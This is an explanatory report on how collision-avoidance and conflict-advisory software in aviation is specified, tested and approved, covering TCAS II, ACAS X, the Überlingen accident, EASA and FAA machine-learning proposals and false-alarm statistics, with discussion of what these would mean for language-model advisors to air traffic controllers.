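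Holloway and Graydon emphasise that DO-178C depends on a separate safety assessment to set the right software level and on correct system requirements. If the requirements are bad, following the standard helps developers implement bad requirements correctly. They say that aviation engineers understand this well, but that DO-178C alone would serve other fields badly if software developers there write their own requirements. Developers at companies that build products on language models often do so.

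A warning system can meet its specification and still give many unnecessary alerts. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) used on airliners as effective and "operating as designed", although in some situations more than 80% of its alerts came during normal procedures with no risk of collision. Stricter software checks would not have removed these alerts, because the specification called for them.

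### TCAS II's rules and ACAS X's table

The current version, TCAS II, is compulsory on large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide. It measures the distance, direction and height of nearby aircraft by exchanging radio signals with them. If one becomes a potential threat, the pilots hear "traffic, traffic". If the danger grows, they hear a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb". These advisories concern only height, never turns. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that they don't send both aircraft the same way.

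TCAS II chooses an advisory by fixed rules. It extends both flight paths in straight lines and estimates how soon and how closely the aircraft will pass. If both numbers are small, it models a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after 5 seconds, and picks the direction that gives more separation. It then selects the gentlest climb or descent that gives enough separation. Many other rules handle sensor errors, late reactions and advisories that need to change. The FAA report *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010) says that the justification for some of these rules "has been lost".

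For the successor, ACAS X, engineers modeled how aircraft move and how pilots respond, with a probability for each possibility, instead of writing rules about when to alert. They gave each bad outcome a penalty, which is very large for a near mid-air collision and small for an advisory, with an extra penalty for reversing or strengthening an advisory. A computer then works out which action has the lowest expected penalty in every situation.

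This kind of problem is called a Markov decision process. If *J*(*s*) is the lowest expected cost from situation *s*, then

*J*(*s*) = the minimum over actions *a* of [ cost of *a* + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × *J*(*s′*) ]

where *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to situation *s′* one step later. The computer starts at the moment of possible collision, where the costs are known, and works backwards.

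An invented example with small numbers shows the method. Heights come in blocks, and the aircraft collide if they are in the same block at the final moment. A collision costs 1,000 and each step with an advisory costs 10. Without an advisory, the aircraft stays in its block with probability 0.6 and drifts up or down one block with probability 0.2 each. With "climb", it rises one block with probability 0.8, rises two with probability 0.1 and stays where it is with probability 0.1. One step before the possible collision, the expected costs are:

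| Position relative to the other aircraft | No advisory | "Climb" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two blocks above | 0 | 10 | No advisory |
| One block above | 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 | 10 | "Climb" |
| Same block | 0.6 × 1,000 = 600 | 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 110 | "Climb" |

If an aircraft is two blocks above with two steps to go and gets no advisory, there is a 20% chance that it drifts down a block and needs a "climb" on the next step, so the expected penalty is 0.2 × 10 = 2. An immediate "climb" has a penalty of 10, so waiting is better, even though a collision is still possible.

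Kochenderfer and colleagues found a similar delay in a simplified version of ACAS X. The delay, which TCAS II doesn't have, surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are at nearly the same height, it can be best to wait and see which ends up higher, because an early advisory might be unnecessary or need reversing.

Setting the costs is a policy decision. In the example, an advisory has a cost of 10 and a collision has a cost of 1,000, so an advisory is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a collision by more than one percentage point. Doubling the cost of an advisory would produce fewer false alarms but more collisions. TCAS II's thresholds involve the same tradeoff, but a regulator can see and dispute it much more easily in ACAS X's cost figures.

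The real problem can have as many as 10 million states. In 2012 an ordinary desktop computer took about 10 minutes to solve it and store the answers in a table of about 300 megabytes. Once a second in flight, ACAS X estimates where the aircraft are and looks up the best action in the table. The design relies heavily on probabilities, but the finished table is fixed, so the same sequence of sensor readings should always produce the same advisory. Engineers can also plot any slice of the table and look for strange behaviour.

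*Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) explains that ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X, gives vertical advisories equivalent to those of TCAS II to minimise retraining and confusion among pilots who already knew the older system.

### Simulated encounters and the risk ratio

The table is only optimal for the model that produced it, so the developers also needed to test it on more realistic traffic. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe four sources of test encounters. The developers replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had given an alert. Because near mid-air collisions are too rare to study from recordings alone, they also generated artificial encounters with a statistical model of US traffic. Separate simulations covered particular procedures, such as approaches to parallel runways, sometimes with deliberate pilot or controller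 errors. Stress tests used unlikely encounters that are very hard to resolve. *ACAS X*, from MGHPCC, the computing centre that hosts some of this work, reports a total of billions of virtual flight hours.

The main safety measure is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of a near mid-air collision with the system / probability without it

Engineers estimate the risk ratio by running the same encounters with and without the system. Suppose a million simulated encounters include 2,000 near mid-air collisions when neither aircraft has a warning system. In the 2012 study, TCAS had a risk ratio of 0.0896 and the ACAS X prototype 0.0480. At those ratios, the 2,000 would fall to about 179 with TCAS and 96 with ACAS X, which is 46% fewer than with TCAS. (The study also states that ACAS X "improves safety by 54%", but this seems to be the ACAS X ratio divided by the TCAS ratio.) Chance could easily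 move a count of 96 up or down by 20, which is one reason the test sets have to be so large.

The 96 remaining collisions could all be ones that the system failed to prevent, or some could be new ones that it caused by sending an aircraft the wrong way. The risk ratio combines the two kinds, so an authority should ask for a separate count of each, even when the ratio is good.

The risk ratio also depends on whether pilots follow the system. Suppose the ratio is 0.05 when they do, but one pilot in ten ignores the system and is no safer than without it. The overall ratio is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145, almost three times as high.

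The choice of encounters matters just as much. The ACAS X developers left parallel approaches out of the model they used for optimisation, and in tests of those approaches the prototype gave 10,363 advisories, compared with 7,580 for TCAS. They also revised the logic over six rounds of testing on all four sources, and the published results seem to come from the same sources. With so many encounters, the developers are unlikely to have tuned the system to individual cases, but an approval test should still include encounters they have never seen.

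Mathematical proofs also depend on their assumptions. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) note in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that earlier analyses of TCAS and ACAS X severely restricted how the other aircraft could manoeuvre, which limits what those analyses guarantee in real traffic.

### Whom to obey

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had working TCAS units. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders. The times below come from its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

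| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" from TCAS |
| 43 | The controller in Zurich begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | The Tupolev's pilots start to descend; TCAS advises them to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent to the controller |
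| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to increase its climb |
| 0 | The aircraft collide, both still descending |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down.

The BFU found that the regulations and instructions for TCAS were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". MiGFlug's *Überlingen* notes that the TCAS pilot's guide called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, which could suggest that pilots should put the controller's instructions first. US rules already required pilots to follow TCAS, but according to the aviation writer Albright, the international rules did not cover this. The BFU also blamed the controller for noticing the conflict too late, and the Swiss air navigation company for letting one controller work alone at night while another rested.

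A check against the specification would not have found a fault in the TCAS advisories. The units issued advisories in opposite directions, and the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had complied. But the designers had not allowed for a crew manoeuvring against its advisory. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that TCAS could have prevented the collision by detecting that the Tupolev was not complying and reversing the Boeing's advisory to a climb. The logic at the time did not allow this reversal, and engineers later changed it.

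According to MiGFlug, the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules in November 2003 so that a resolution advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction. A fixed priority is sensible because a crew with 36 seconds left can't investigate which source is better informed. The priority also has to be the same for all crews, since the coordinated manoeuvre works only if both crews follow it.

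A language model advisor would add another source of advice that might contradict the others. In the illustrative timeline for a 90-second conflict warning, the controller had to start speaking with 45 seconds left. The Zurich controller started 43 seconds before the collision, and the opposite TCAS advisory came 7 seconds later. An advisor that used all the time this timeline allows could therefore lead a controller to make the same mistake.

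At Überlingen, the first TCAS alert came 50 seconds before the collision. If the instruction and the pilot's readback had to be finished before an alert that early, the controller would have to start speaking 15 seconds earlier, leaving 5 of the 20 seconds set aside for advice. The loss would be smaller at low altitude, where TCAS alerts later.

The controller may also not know that TCAS has issued an advisory. In Zurich, the Boeing's report came 23 seconds after the advisory. An advisor that relied on the same radio calls would lack the same information, and could recommend a descent to an aircraft that had a TCAS advisory to climb. The approval should therefore set a time after which the advisor stops recommending height changes, and require it to stop giving advice about any aircraft whose crew has reported a resolution advisory. The approval should also specify what controllers should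 do if the ordinary conflict alert sounds but the advisor reports no conflict.

### How a language model compares

| | Fixed rules, such as iFACTS and TCAS II | Optimised table, ACAS X | Language model advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Written rules for the tool's behaviour | A model of aircraft and pilots, with a cost for each outcome | Written instructions and training examples, but no full definition of a correct answer |
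| Repeatability | Same output for the same input | Same output for the same input | Output can vary, and small changes in wording can matter |
| Test method | Tests based on requirements, code coverage and sometimes proof | Recorded and simulated encounters, with ordinary software checks for the program that reads the table | Separate benchmarks and small simulator trials |
| Accepted residual error | Wrong predictions that still follow the specification | A measured collision risk and alert rate, both above zero | No agreed limit |
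| Treatment of changes | Analyse the impact and repeat the affected checks | Generate a new table and rerun the encounters | Any answer may change, so repeat all the tests |

The biggest gap is that a language model has no written specification of its trade-offs. ACAS X also has no handwritten rule for each situation, but anyone can read the penalties its designers chose. Nobody can look up how many unnecessary turns a language model would advise to prevent one collision. An applicant could partly fill this gap by publishing a set of penalties and using them to score the simulated result of each piece of advice. This would show whether the advice was good by an agreed standard, but not why the model gave it.

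Tracing and coverage lose most of their value too. A neural network runs much the same code for every input, so a single question about the weather could cover nearly all of it without testing any knowledge of air traffic. No line of code corresponds to a requirement such as "keep aircraft 5 miles apart". Regulators are therefore developing learning assurance, which relies on evidence about data and training. The software around the model, such as the radar feed, the display and the timer that discards late answers, is still ordinary software that developers can check under DO-278A.

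Even with better repeatability, a language model would be harder to check than ACAS X, because the number of possible inputs is practically unlimited. Developers can compare two versions of the ACAS X table entry by entry, but after retraining a language model they can only compare samples of its answers. Retraining that improves the model's advice on turns could also make its advice on altitude worse.

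Simulated encounters are the most useful part of the existing process for a language model advisor, but the risk ratio needs a different baseline. For TCAS, engineers can simulate what happens if nobody intervenes. An advisor has to be better than a controller working alone, who already resolves almost every conflict. Suppose controllers alone would allow 10 losses of separation in 100,000 conflicts. If an advisor prevented 8 of those but misled controllers into 12 new ones, there would be 14, for a risk ratio of 1.4. A test that included only the 10 original failures would miss the 12 new ones and give a ratio of 0.2.

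## What do regulators require of machine-learning and language model advice?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published detailed proposals for approving machine learning, but its first draft regulations leave out generative systems such as language models. The FAA has set out general principles and agrees with each applicant individually on the evidence required. A company seeking approval today for a language model that advises controllers would therefore have to negotiate much of what it must prove. The proposals still give a good idea of what regulators would ask for, and several of those requirements would be hard for a language model to meet.

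### The European proposals

Before EASA drafts regulations for a new technology, it explores the technology in a concept paper, which is guidance and not law. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA classes language models as hybrid AI, a category for combinations of techniques, which it leaves to later issues.

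Proposed Issue 03 followed on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) announced that the new issue adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), symbolic AI (reasoning from explicitly stated knowledge) and systems that run with little or no human involvement. The announcement does not mention language models, but *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby.vercel.app, 2026), a blog summary of the opening chapters, reports that they are now in scope. EASA's library page lists only the proposed version, so applicants don't yet have final wording to work from.

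EASA published the draft regulations in a separate document, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They cover supervised learning (from labelled examples) and unsupervised learning (finding patterns in unlabelled data) but leave generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the draft initially limits how critical an AI system's job can be and rules out systems that keep learning in service.

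The comment period closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had not published its responses as of 10 September. A second proposal, originally due in 2026, will adapt the general requirements to each area of aviation. Air traffic controllers and pilots work under different rules, so an applicant needs both the general requirements and those for its area.

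Even without the exclusion, the draft would suit language models poorly. Developers usually train a language model in stages, first to predict the next word in unlabelled text, then on examples of good answers, and often with reinforcement learning after that. The draft covers methods like the first two but not reinforcement learning, although all three shape the advice a controller would read.

Until the regulations are final, EASA can approve a product under conditions written for that one project. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain how the agency bases these conditions on its concept papers. All three work for aerospace manufacturers, which would save money if Europe and the United States accepted the same evidence, but their paper is the most detailed comparison of the two systems available.

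### Who makes the decision

EASA sorts AI systems into four levels by how they divide work between person and machine. EASA (2026) summarised the levels in a September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, and the blog summary of Issue 03 describes their subdivisions. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Software analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision | Sorting recorded radar data overnight |
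| 1A | Software improves what the person perceives | Highlighting two converging aircraft |
| 1B | Software helps the person choose | Suggesting "turn left heading 270" |
| 2A | Software acts towards the person's goal, and the person can override it | Sending speed changes to keep the spacing a controller has set |
| 2B | Person and software share a goal and adjust the plan together | Dividing the traffic in a sector between them |
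| 3A | Software decides, and a person steps in from a distance if alerted | Separating drones, with one supervisor on call |
| 3B | Software decides with no person involved | Separating drones with nobody on call |

An advisor that suggests a turn and leaves the controller to accept or reject it belongs at level 1B. A small software change could move it to level 2. If the advisor sent its instruction to the aircraft unless the controller cancelled it within ten seconds, the advisor would be taking the action and the controller would only be supervising.

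The level depends on who formally decides, regardless of how long that person has to decide. An advisor that suggests a turn is at level 1B whether it does so ten minutes or 15 seconds before a conflict. With 15 seconds left, a controller who has no plan yet may have little choice but to follow the advice. An application should therefore state the time available to decide as well as the level.

The AI level is also separate from the assurance level, so an advisor at AI level 1 can still need the most rigorous development and checking. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote the manager of EASA's AI programme as saying that the agency will not initially accept machine learning in components at assurance levels A or B, the two highest. They add that developers can't claim a lower level for a network just because it is a small part of a bigger system.

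Because of this limit, the hazard assessment for an advisor depends largely on whether the controller can be relied on to catch bad advice. A wrong turn recommended by the advisor could put two aircraft on a collision course. The applicant might argue that the controller would normally reject the turn, so the worst realistic effect is a heavier workload or a smaller safety margin, and level C is enough. If the regulator doesn't accept the controller as a dependable check, the same software belongs at level A or B and is not eligible.

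The applicant needs measurements of how often controllers reject wrong advice in the time they would really have. The onboard collision avoidance system cannot be relied on to catch whatever the controller misses. It could not do so at Überlingen because one crew followed the controller instead of the system.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Because engineers can't trace learned behaviour to lines of code, EASA asks for learning assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model meets its requirements at a stated level of performance. The model must also generalise to cases outside its training data and be robust to small disturbances in the input.

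Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, going down one side from requirements to code and up the other from tests of small parts to tests of the whole system. A second V for the learning turns the drawing into a W. One of the worked examples in Issue 02 from EASA is a tool that predicts how fast aircraft climb and descend. The steps for a tool of that kind might be as follows, with invented numbers:

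1. Engineers write the requirement, which is to predict an airliner's height five minutes ahead to within 500 feet in 99% of climbs.
2. They state the conditions of use, such as a list of aircraft types and a maximum wind speed.
3. They collect recorded climbs, correct errors, look for gaps (perhaps there are few heavy aircraft on hot days) and split the records into training, validation and test sets.
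4. They train several models on the training set and use the validation set to choose one.
5. They measure the chosen model on the test set, which had no part in training it or choosing it.
6. They freeze the model, move it to the computer that will run it in service and check that its predictions are still the same.
7. They connect it to the air traffic system and test the whole.

The first five steps make up the V for learning, and the last two belong to the V for implementation. Step 6 is easy to overlook. Developers often train a model on powerful machines and then compress it to run on smaller ones, and the rounding can change an answer.

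EASA also asks for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which are limits on how much worse the model could be on new cases than in its tests. In the simplest version, engineers test a frozen model on *n* independent cases and measure an error rate *e*. With a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, the true error rate is no higher than

*e* + √( ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n* )

With 10,000 test climbs, a measured error rate of 1% and *δ* = 0.05, the extra term is 1.2 percentage points. Engineers could then say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 2.2%. That limit is too high, because the requirement in this example allows only 1%.

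The formula accounts for bad luck in choosing the test cases, but not for choosing them from the wrong population. If the 10,000 climbs all took place in summer, they provide little evidence about winter. The engineers would also invalidate the calculation if they changed the model after seeing the test results and then reused the same cases. Language model developers can easily do this by accident, since they can rewrite a prompt in a minute and rerun the test.

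### Applying learning assurance to a language model

Step 3 is the biggest obstacle. EASA expects developers to document the training data and check that it is complete, accurate and correctly labelled for the intended use. An air traffic organisation that buys a commercial language model can do this for the examples and instructions it adds, but normally not for the billions of pages the supplier used. "Complete" also has no clear meaning for a collection that mixes aviation manuals with novels and forum posts.

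Each way around this problem has a drawback. The supplier could open its records to the regulator or to an independent assessor. In its September paper, EASA suggests that authorities decide early what they can review directly and what may need independent assessment. The applicant could instead train a smaller model on data it controls, but would probably lose some of the broad ability that made a language model attractive. Or the regulator could accept more testing in place of the missing records, which is reasonable only if the tests can find the kind of fault that a data review would have found.

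Keeping the model fixed is easier, but the contract with the supplier has to cover it. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA approves a frozen model on a known computing platform, and that changing either means analysing which evidence is still valid. Suppliers sometimes update hosted language models without any action by the customer. An approved advisor would need a version that the supplier can't change, retire or move to different hardware at short notice.

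A model can also, in effect, keep learning after its weights are frozen if it uses stored notes. GPT-4o, for example, did best in the BlueSky simulator when it could consult notes from earlier conflicts. If an advisor in service added a note after each shift, its advice in June could differ from the advice the authority approved in January. Regulators should therefore treat such notes as part of the approved product.

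### The conditions of use

The operational design domain is the set of stated conditions in which a system is meant to work and for which evidence exists. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that the domain also determines which data developers need, because the training and test cases have to cover it. The blog summary of Issue 03 describes the domain as a substitute for tracing behaviour to requirements. Engineers can show that the system was built and tested for the situation, even though nobody can identify the rule behind its answer.

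An applicant might limit a conflict advisor to one sector, two aircraft, radar data less than ten seconds old and crews that have not declared an emergency. Ordinary software can check these conditions and withhold the advice if any of them is not met. The applicant can also restrict the type of advice. The model in the *ChatATC* experiment was far more reliable with altitude changes than with turns, so it might be better to seek approval for altitude advice alone.

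Limits on language are much harder to set. An advisor that listens to the radio will hear accents, interference, interrupted calls and requests that no test included. A domain that includes "radio calls in English" needs evidence from real audio, because good results on clean transcripts may not hold for it, as the Changi test showed.

A narrow domain is easier to approve, but it can make the advisor less useful. Controllers most want help when storms close part of a sector and several aircraft request new routes at once, but an advisor limited to two aircraft would stop giving advice in that situation. Controllers also need to know whether the advisor is silent because it has reached a limit or because the traffic is safe, so the display should show which. Simulator tests should include the moment when the advisor stops giving advice.

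### Explanations in time to use them

EASA distinguishes explanations for engineers and investigators from operational explainability, which is for the person using the system. The definition that Bezzecchi and colleagues quote requires understandable, reliable and relevant information, given at the right time and with the right amount of detail.

Language models write understandable explanations, but making those explanations reliable is harder. The model produces its explanation by the same process as its advice, so a convincing reason may be false or may not be what led to the answer. Llama 3 justified its 500-foot gap as more than the required 2,000 feet. A busy controller might have noticed the confident "more than required" and missed the numbers.

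The safer explanation is a short list of facts that conventional software calculates, such as "now passing 2 miles apart in 70 seconds; with this turn, 6 miles". The controller can compare those figures with the radar picture. The figures don't explain why the model recommended a left turn rather than a descent. Engineers can study that later, but a controller with half a minute to act mainly needs to know whether the turn is safe.

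EASA expects AI systems to record data for monitoring and accident investigation. For a language model, that means storing the exact input, the prompt, the model version and the answer, since rerunning the model might not reproduce the answer. Investigators would also need to know when the advice appeared on the screen and what the controller did next.

### Why a human in the loop is not enough

Developers of advisory tools often point out that a person still makes the final decision. Kairós Aeroespacial, whose cockpit tool FOR-DEC AI helps crews compare options, states that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". The tool was one of ten finalists in a contest at EASA's September conference, according to Ryan. The audience voted for the winners, so a place in the final is a sign of interest, not approval. The company's statement correctly assigns responsibility, but it would be equally true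 if a crew read the first option and followed it without thinking.

EASA does not accept that argument by itself. It wrote in its September paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The agency asks for the human to have a workable role, with training, clear responsibility, and ways to override the system and to recover when something goes wrong. It also suggests that authorities ask whether the expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. For a conflict advisor, the applicant could answer with a timeline for each step, measured in a simulator when the sector is busy.

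Under the same paper, an AI tool that an approved organisation uses may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Qualification is a formal demonstration that a tool is dependable enough for its job. If people rely on the output for safety without that check, the tool needs qualification to match the risk. For example, an engineer might use a language model to draft test cases and then review every one against the requirements. The model could miss something, as a human author could, but the review is there to catch it.

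An applicant would have a weak case for claiming the same relief for a conflict advisor on the grounds that the controller verifies each suggestion. A controller with ten seconds can check a turn against the nearest aircraft but probably not against every aircraft in the sector, so the check isn't full. It is also hardly independent if the controller reads the suggestion before forming a view. A separate program that calculated the result of the turn from radar data would come closer to what EASA describes, but only for what it can calculate.

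### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it as a strategy that will change with experience and does not set detailed rules for certification. The agency wants to use its existing procedures wherever they still work, start with tools whose failure would do little harm, and approve "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, before "learning" ones. It warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design it.

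When existing procedures don't fit, the FAA and the applicant agree on the evidence in a document called an issue paper. Collins Aerospace did this for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. The company described the network and its conditions of use, where the training data came from, how the network was trained and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper explaining how this evidence can satisfy its rules. Cofer, one of the three authors of this account, works for Collins.

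It is a useful precedent for machine-learning advice, but only loosely comparable to advice during a conflict. The network was only at level D, a poor recommendation would mostly waste fuel, and pilots have minutes to consider it. Because the network replaced a slower conventional algorithm, engineers could also presumably calculate the right answer for any number of test cases, which they can't do for language model advice to a controller.

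In meetings with industry, the FAA has named six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements. The last column gives example questions for a conflict advisor.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Question for a conflict advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output matches the expected output | How often would an instructor accept the advice? |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its stated conditions | What does it suggest for four aircraft if it was built for two? |
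| Expected error | How large the errors will be in use | How often would the advice leave aircraft too close? |
| Confidence | A statistical measure of how good an output is | Is advice with a stated confidence of 90% right nine times in ten? |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly | Does a left turn become a right turn if only the callsign changes? |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Do the examples include every crossing angle and speed? |

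Precision needs some adapting because a conflict can have several good solutions. If the expected output is a left turn and the model suggests a descent that works just as well, simply comparing the two would count the descent as an error. Scoring the simulated result of each suggestion would avoid this.

The list reflects a disagreement between the two regulators. EASA asks for extensive evidence of how developers built the model, while the FAA is more interested in tests of the finished product. The FAA's approach suits a purchased language model better because a customer can test the model without seeing the supplier's records, although the question about data completeness would remain. But tests can miss rare faults, and a review of the training data might reveal, for instance, that a model learned from phrase books with outdated instructions. An authority should want both kinds of evidence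 for advice that could contribute to a collision.

A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE has been writing a shared standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which uses the W-shaped process. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that the first version was planned for mid-2026. They also reported that EASA worried it would come too late for the European rules and that the FAA found it too focused on process. The planned version covers only levels C and D, because the members could not agree on guidance for A and B, the two highest levels. Even when finished, this version would therefore not help an applicant whose hazard assessment put the advisor at level A or B.

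### Time-critical advice in medicine

In American medical law, whether advisory software is regulated depends partly on whether a person can check its advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that supports clinical decisions doesn't count as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't review it. One condition is that professionals can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Another is that the software doesn't analyse medical images or signals from monitoring equipment.

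In 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software for time-critical decisions as a device, reasoning that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking the evidence. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026, but guidance can't remove the condition Congress wrote into the law, that clinicians be able to independently review the basis of a recommendation. Clinicians who have no time for that review can't do it, however well the software displays the basis.

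A language model that suggests treatments to a cancer specialist a week before an appointment, with links to the relevant guidelines and test results, could qualify for the exemption. A model that monitors an anaesthetised patient's blood pressure and suggests a drug dose would not, because it analyses a signal from a monitor. Having a nurse type in the readings might not make it exempt, because the anaesthetist would still have only seconds to review the reasoning. The same model could therefore be exempt in the clinic but regulated in the operating theatre, even if it were equally accurate in both.

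A product that loses the exemption can still be sold if the manufacturer goes through the FDA's procedures for medical devices, which require more evidence as the risk increases. Aviation regulators could usefully copy the principle by requiring more evidence when there is less time to check the advice. EASA's levels don't do this directly, since Level 1B covers advice for the next hour as well as the next 15 seconds.

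Aviation has the better rule on human review. The American exemption depends on whether a professional can review the basis of the advice, even if nobody opens the references the software lists. EASA's proposed relief for tools depends on whether someone actually verifies the output, which an applicant can measure by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers find.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a general law that requires more of high-risk systems, including data quality, record keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives safety components in transport and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses.

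These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists systems for employment, education and migration in the stand-alone group.

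In aviation, most of the duties come through aviation law. The amended text, reproduced in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, requires the authorities to take the high-risk requirements into account when they write aviation rules for AI safety components, and leaves the existing aviation authorities in charge. EASA states on its consultation page that the draft it published in November 2025 is its response to those requirements. A company building an advisor for controllers should therefore watch EASA's two proposals more closely than the dates in the AI Act. The existing rules for air traffic systems still apply, so the delay to 2028 does not allow the company to put an unapproved advisor in a control room.

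## How many false alarms can operators tolerate?

Researchers have not found a single limit. US air traffic controllers have long worked with conflict alerts that are false or unnecessary about half the time or more, and the main field study found that they still responded to the true ones. But they had often seen the conflict already, and they could check an alert by glancing at the radar display. Written advice takes longer to check, so controllers may tolerate fewer false alarms from a language model than from conflict alerts.

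### Why most alerts about rare events are false

The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be true. It depends on three numbers:

- the base rate *b*, which is how often the hazard occurs among all the situations that the tool examines
- the hit rate *h*, which is the share of hazards that trigger an alert
- the false-alarm rate *f*, which is the share of safe situations that trigger an alert

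Out of *N* situations, *bN* are hazards and produce *hbN* true alerts. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are safe and produce *f*(1 − *b*)*N* false ones. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts gives

positive predictive value = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose one pair of aircraft in every 1,000 is in conflict (*b* = 0.001), and a tool detects 99% of conflicts (*h* = 0.99) and flags 1% of safe pairs (*f* = 0.01). Among 100,000 pairs, it gives 99 true alerts and 999 false ones, so only 9% of its alerts are true. Detecting every conflict would add just one true alert. For half of the alerts to be true, *f* must fall to *bh* / (1 − *b*), or about 0.1%.

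Tests that contain many conflicts make this problem easy to miss. Two-thirds of the scenarios in the Californian radio transcript test were dangerous, and 97% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's warnings were true. With the same hit and false-alarm rates but only one danger per 1,000 situations, only 1.5% of its warnings would be true. Three other models raised no false alarms in that test, but this isn't strong evidence that they would do better, because a model that wrongly flags 5% of safe situations has a one-in-five chance of flagging none of the test's 31 safe scenarios.

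### What moving the threshold changes

Most alerting tools calculate a danger score and alert when it passes a threshold. Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the tool then misses more conflicts. The table shows this tradeoff for the example tool, assuming that its danger scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for safe pairs and one for conflicts.

| Safe pairs flagged | False alerts per 100,000 pairs | Conflicts missed, out of 100 | Share of alerts that are true |
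|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 0.1 | 2% |
| 1% | 999 | 1 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 6 | 48% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 18 | 89% |

Using this method to make half of the alerts true causes the tool to miss six times as many conflicts. Only better information, such as more accurate radar data or knowledge of the pilots' intentions, can reduce both false alarms and missed conflicts.

The best row depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as harmful, the third row results in the least harm overall. If it is 1,000 times as harmful, the second row does, even though 91% of its alerts are false. This assumes that false alarms don't affect how people respond to true ones. If controllers ignored a tenth of the true alerts in the second row because they had seen so many false ones, they would respond to only 89 of the 100 conflicts. The third row would then be better if controllers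 responded to all 94 of its true alerts.

Timing involves a similar trade-off. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) gives the example of two aircraft flying towards the same point from opposite directions. One will turn away in 12 seconds, but the software doesn't have this information and gives an alert. Waiting would avoid the false alarm, but if the aircraft didn't turn, the controller would have less time to act.

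The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2006) describes a fatal crash that followed a late alert. In November 2004, a Gulfstream jet approaching Houston in poor visibility struck a light pole and crashed. The low-altitude warning gave the controller only 11.5 seconds, too little time to prevent the accident even with a prompt response. To limit unnecessary alarms, the Federal Aviation Administration had set these warnings to allow for pilots who routinely fly low when they can see the ground. The software could not apply a stricter limit to aircraft in cloud.

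### False alarms in working control rooms

The cry-wolf effect is a slower or less frequent response to true alerts after many false ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for it in radar recordings from five US en route centers. They checked whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed its path in response, how long this took and whether the aircraft lost separation. The journal version of the study covers 495 alerts, of which 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% by center. (The conference version has 497 alerts and 47%.)

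Controllers at centers with more false alerts didn't ignore more of the true alerts or respond to them later, and these centers didn't have more losses of separation. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

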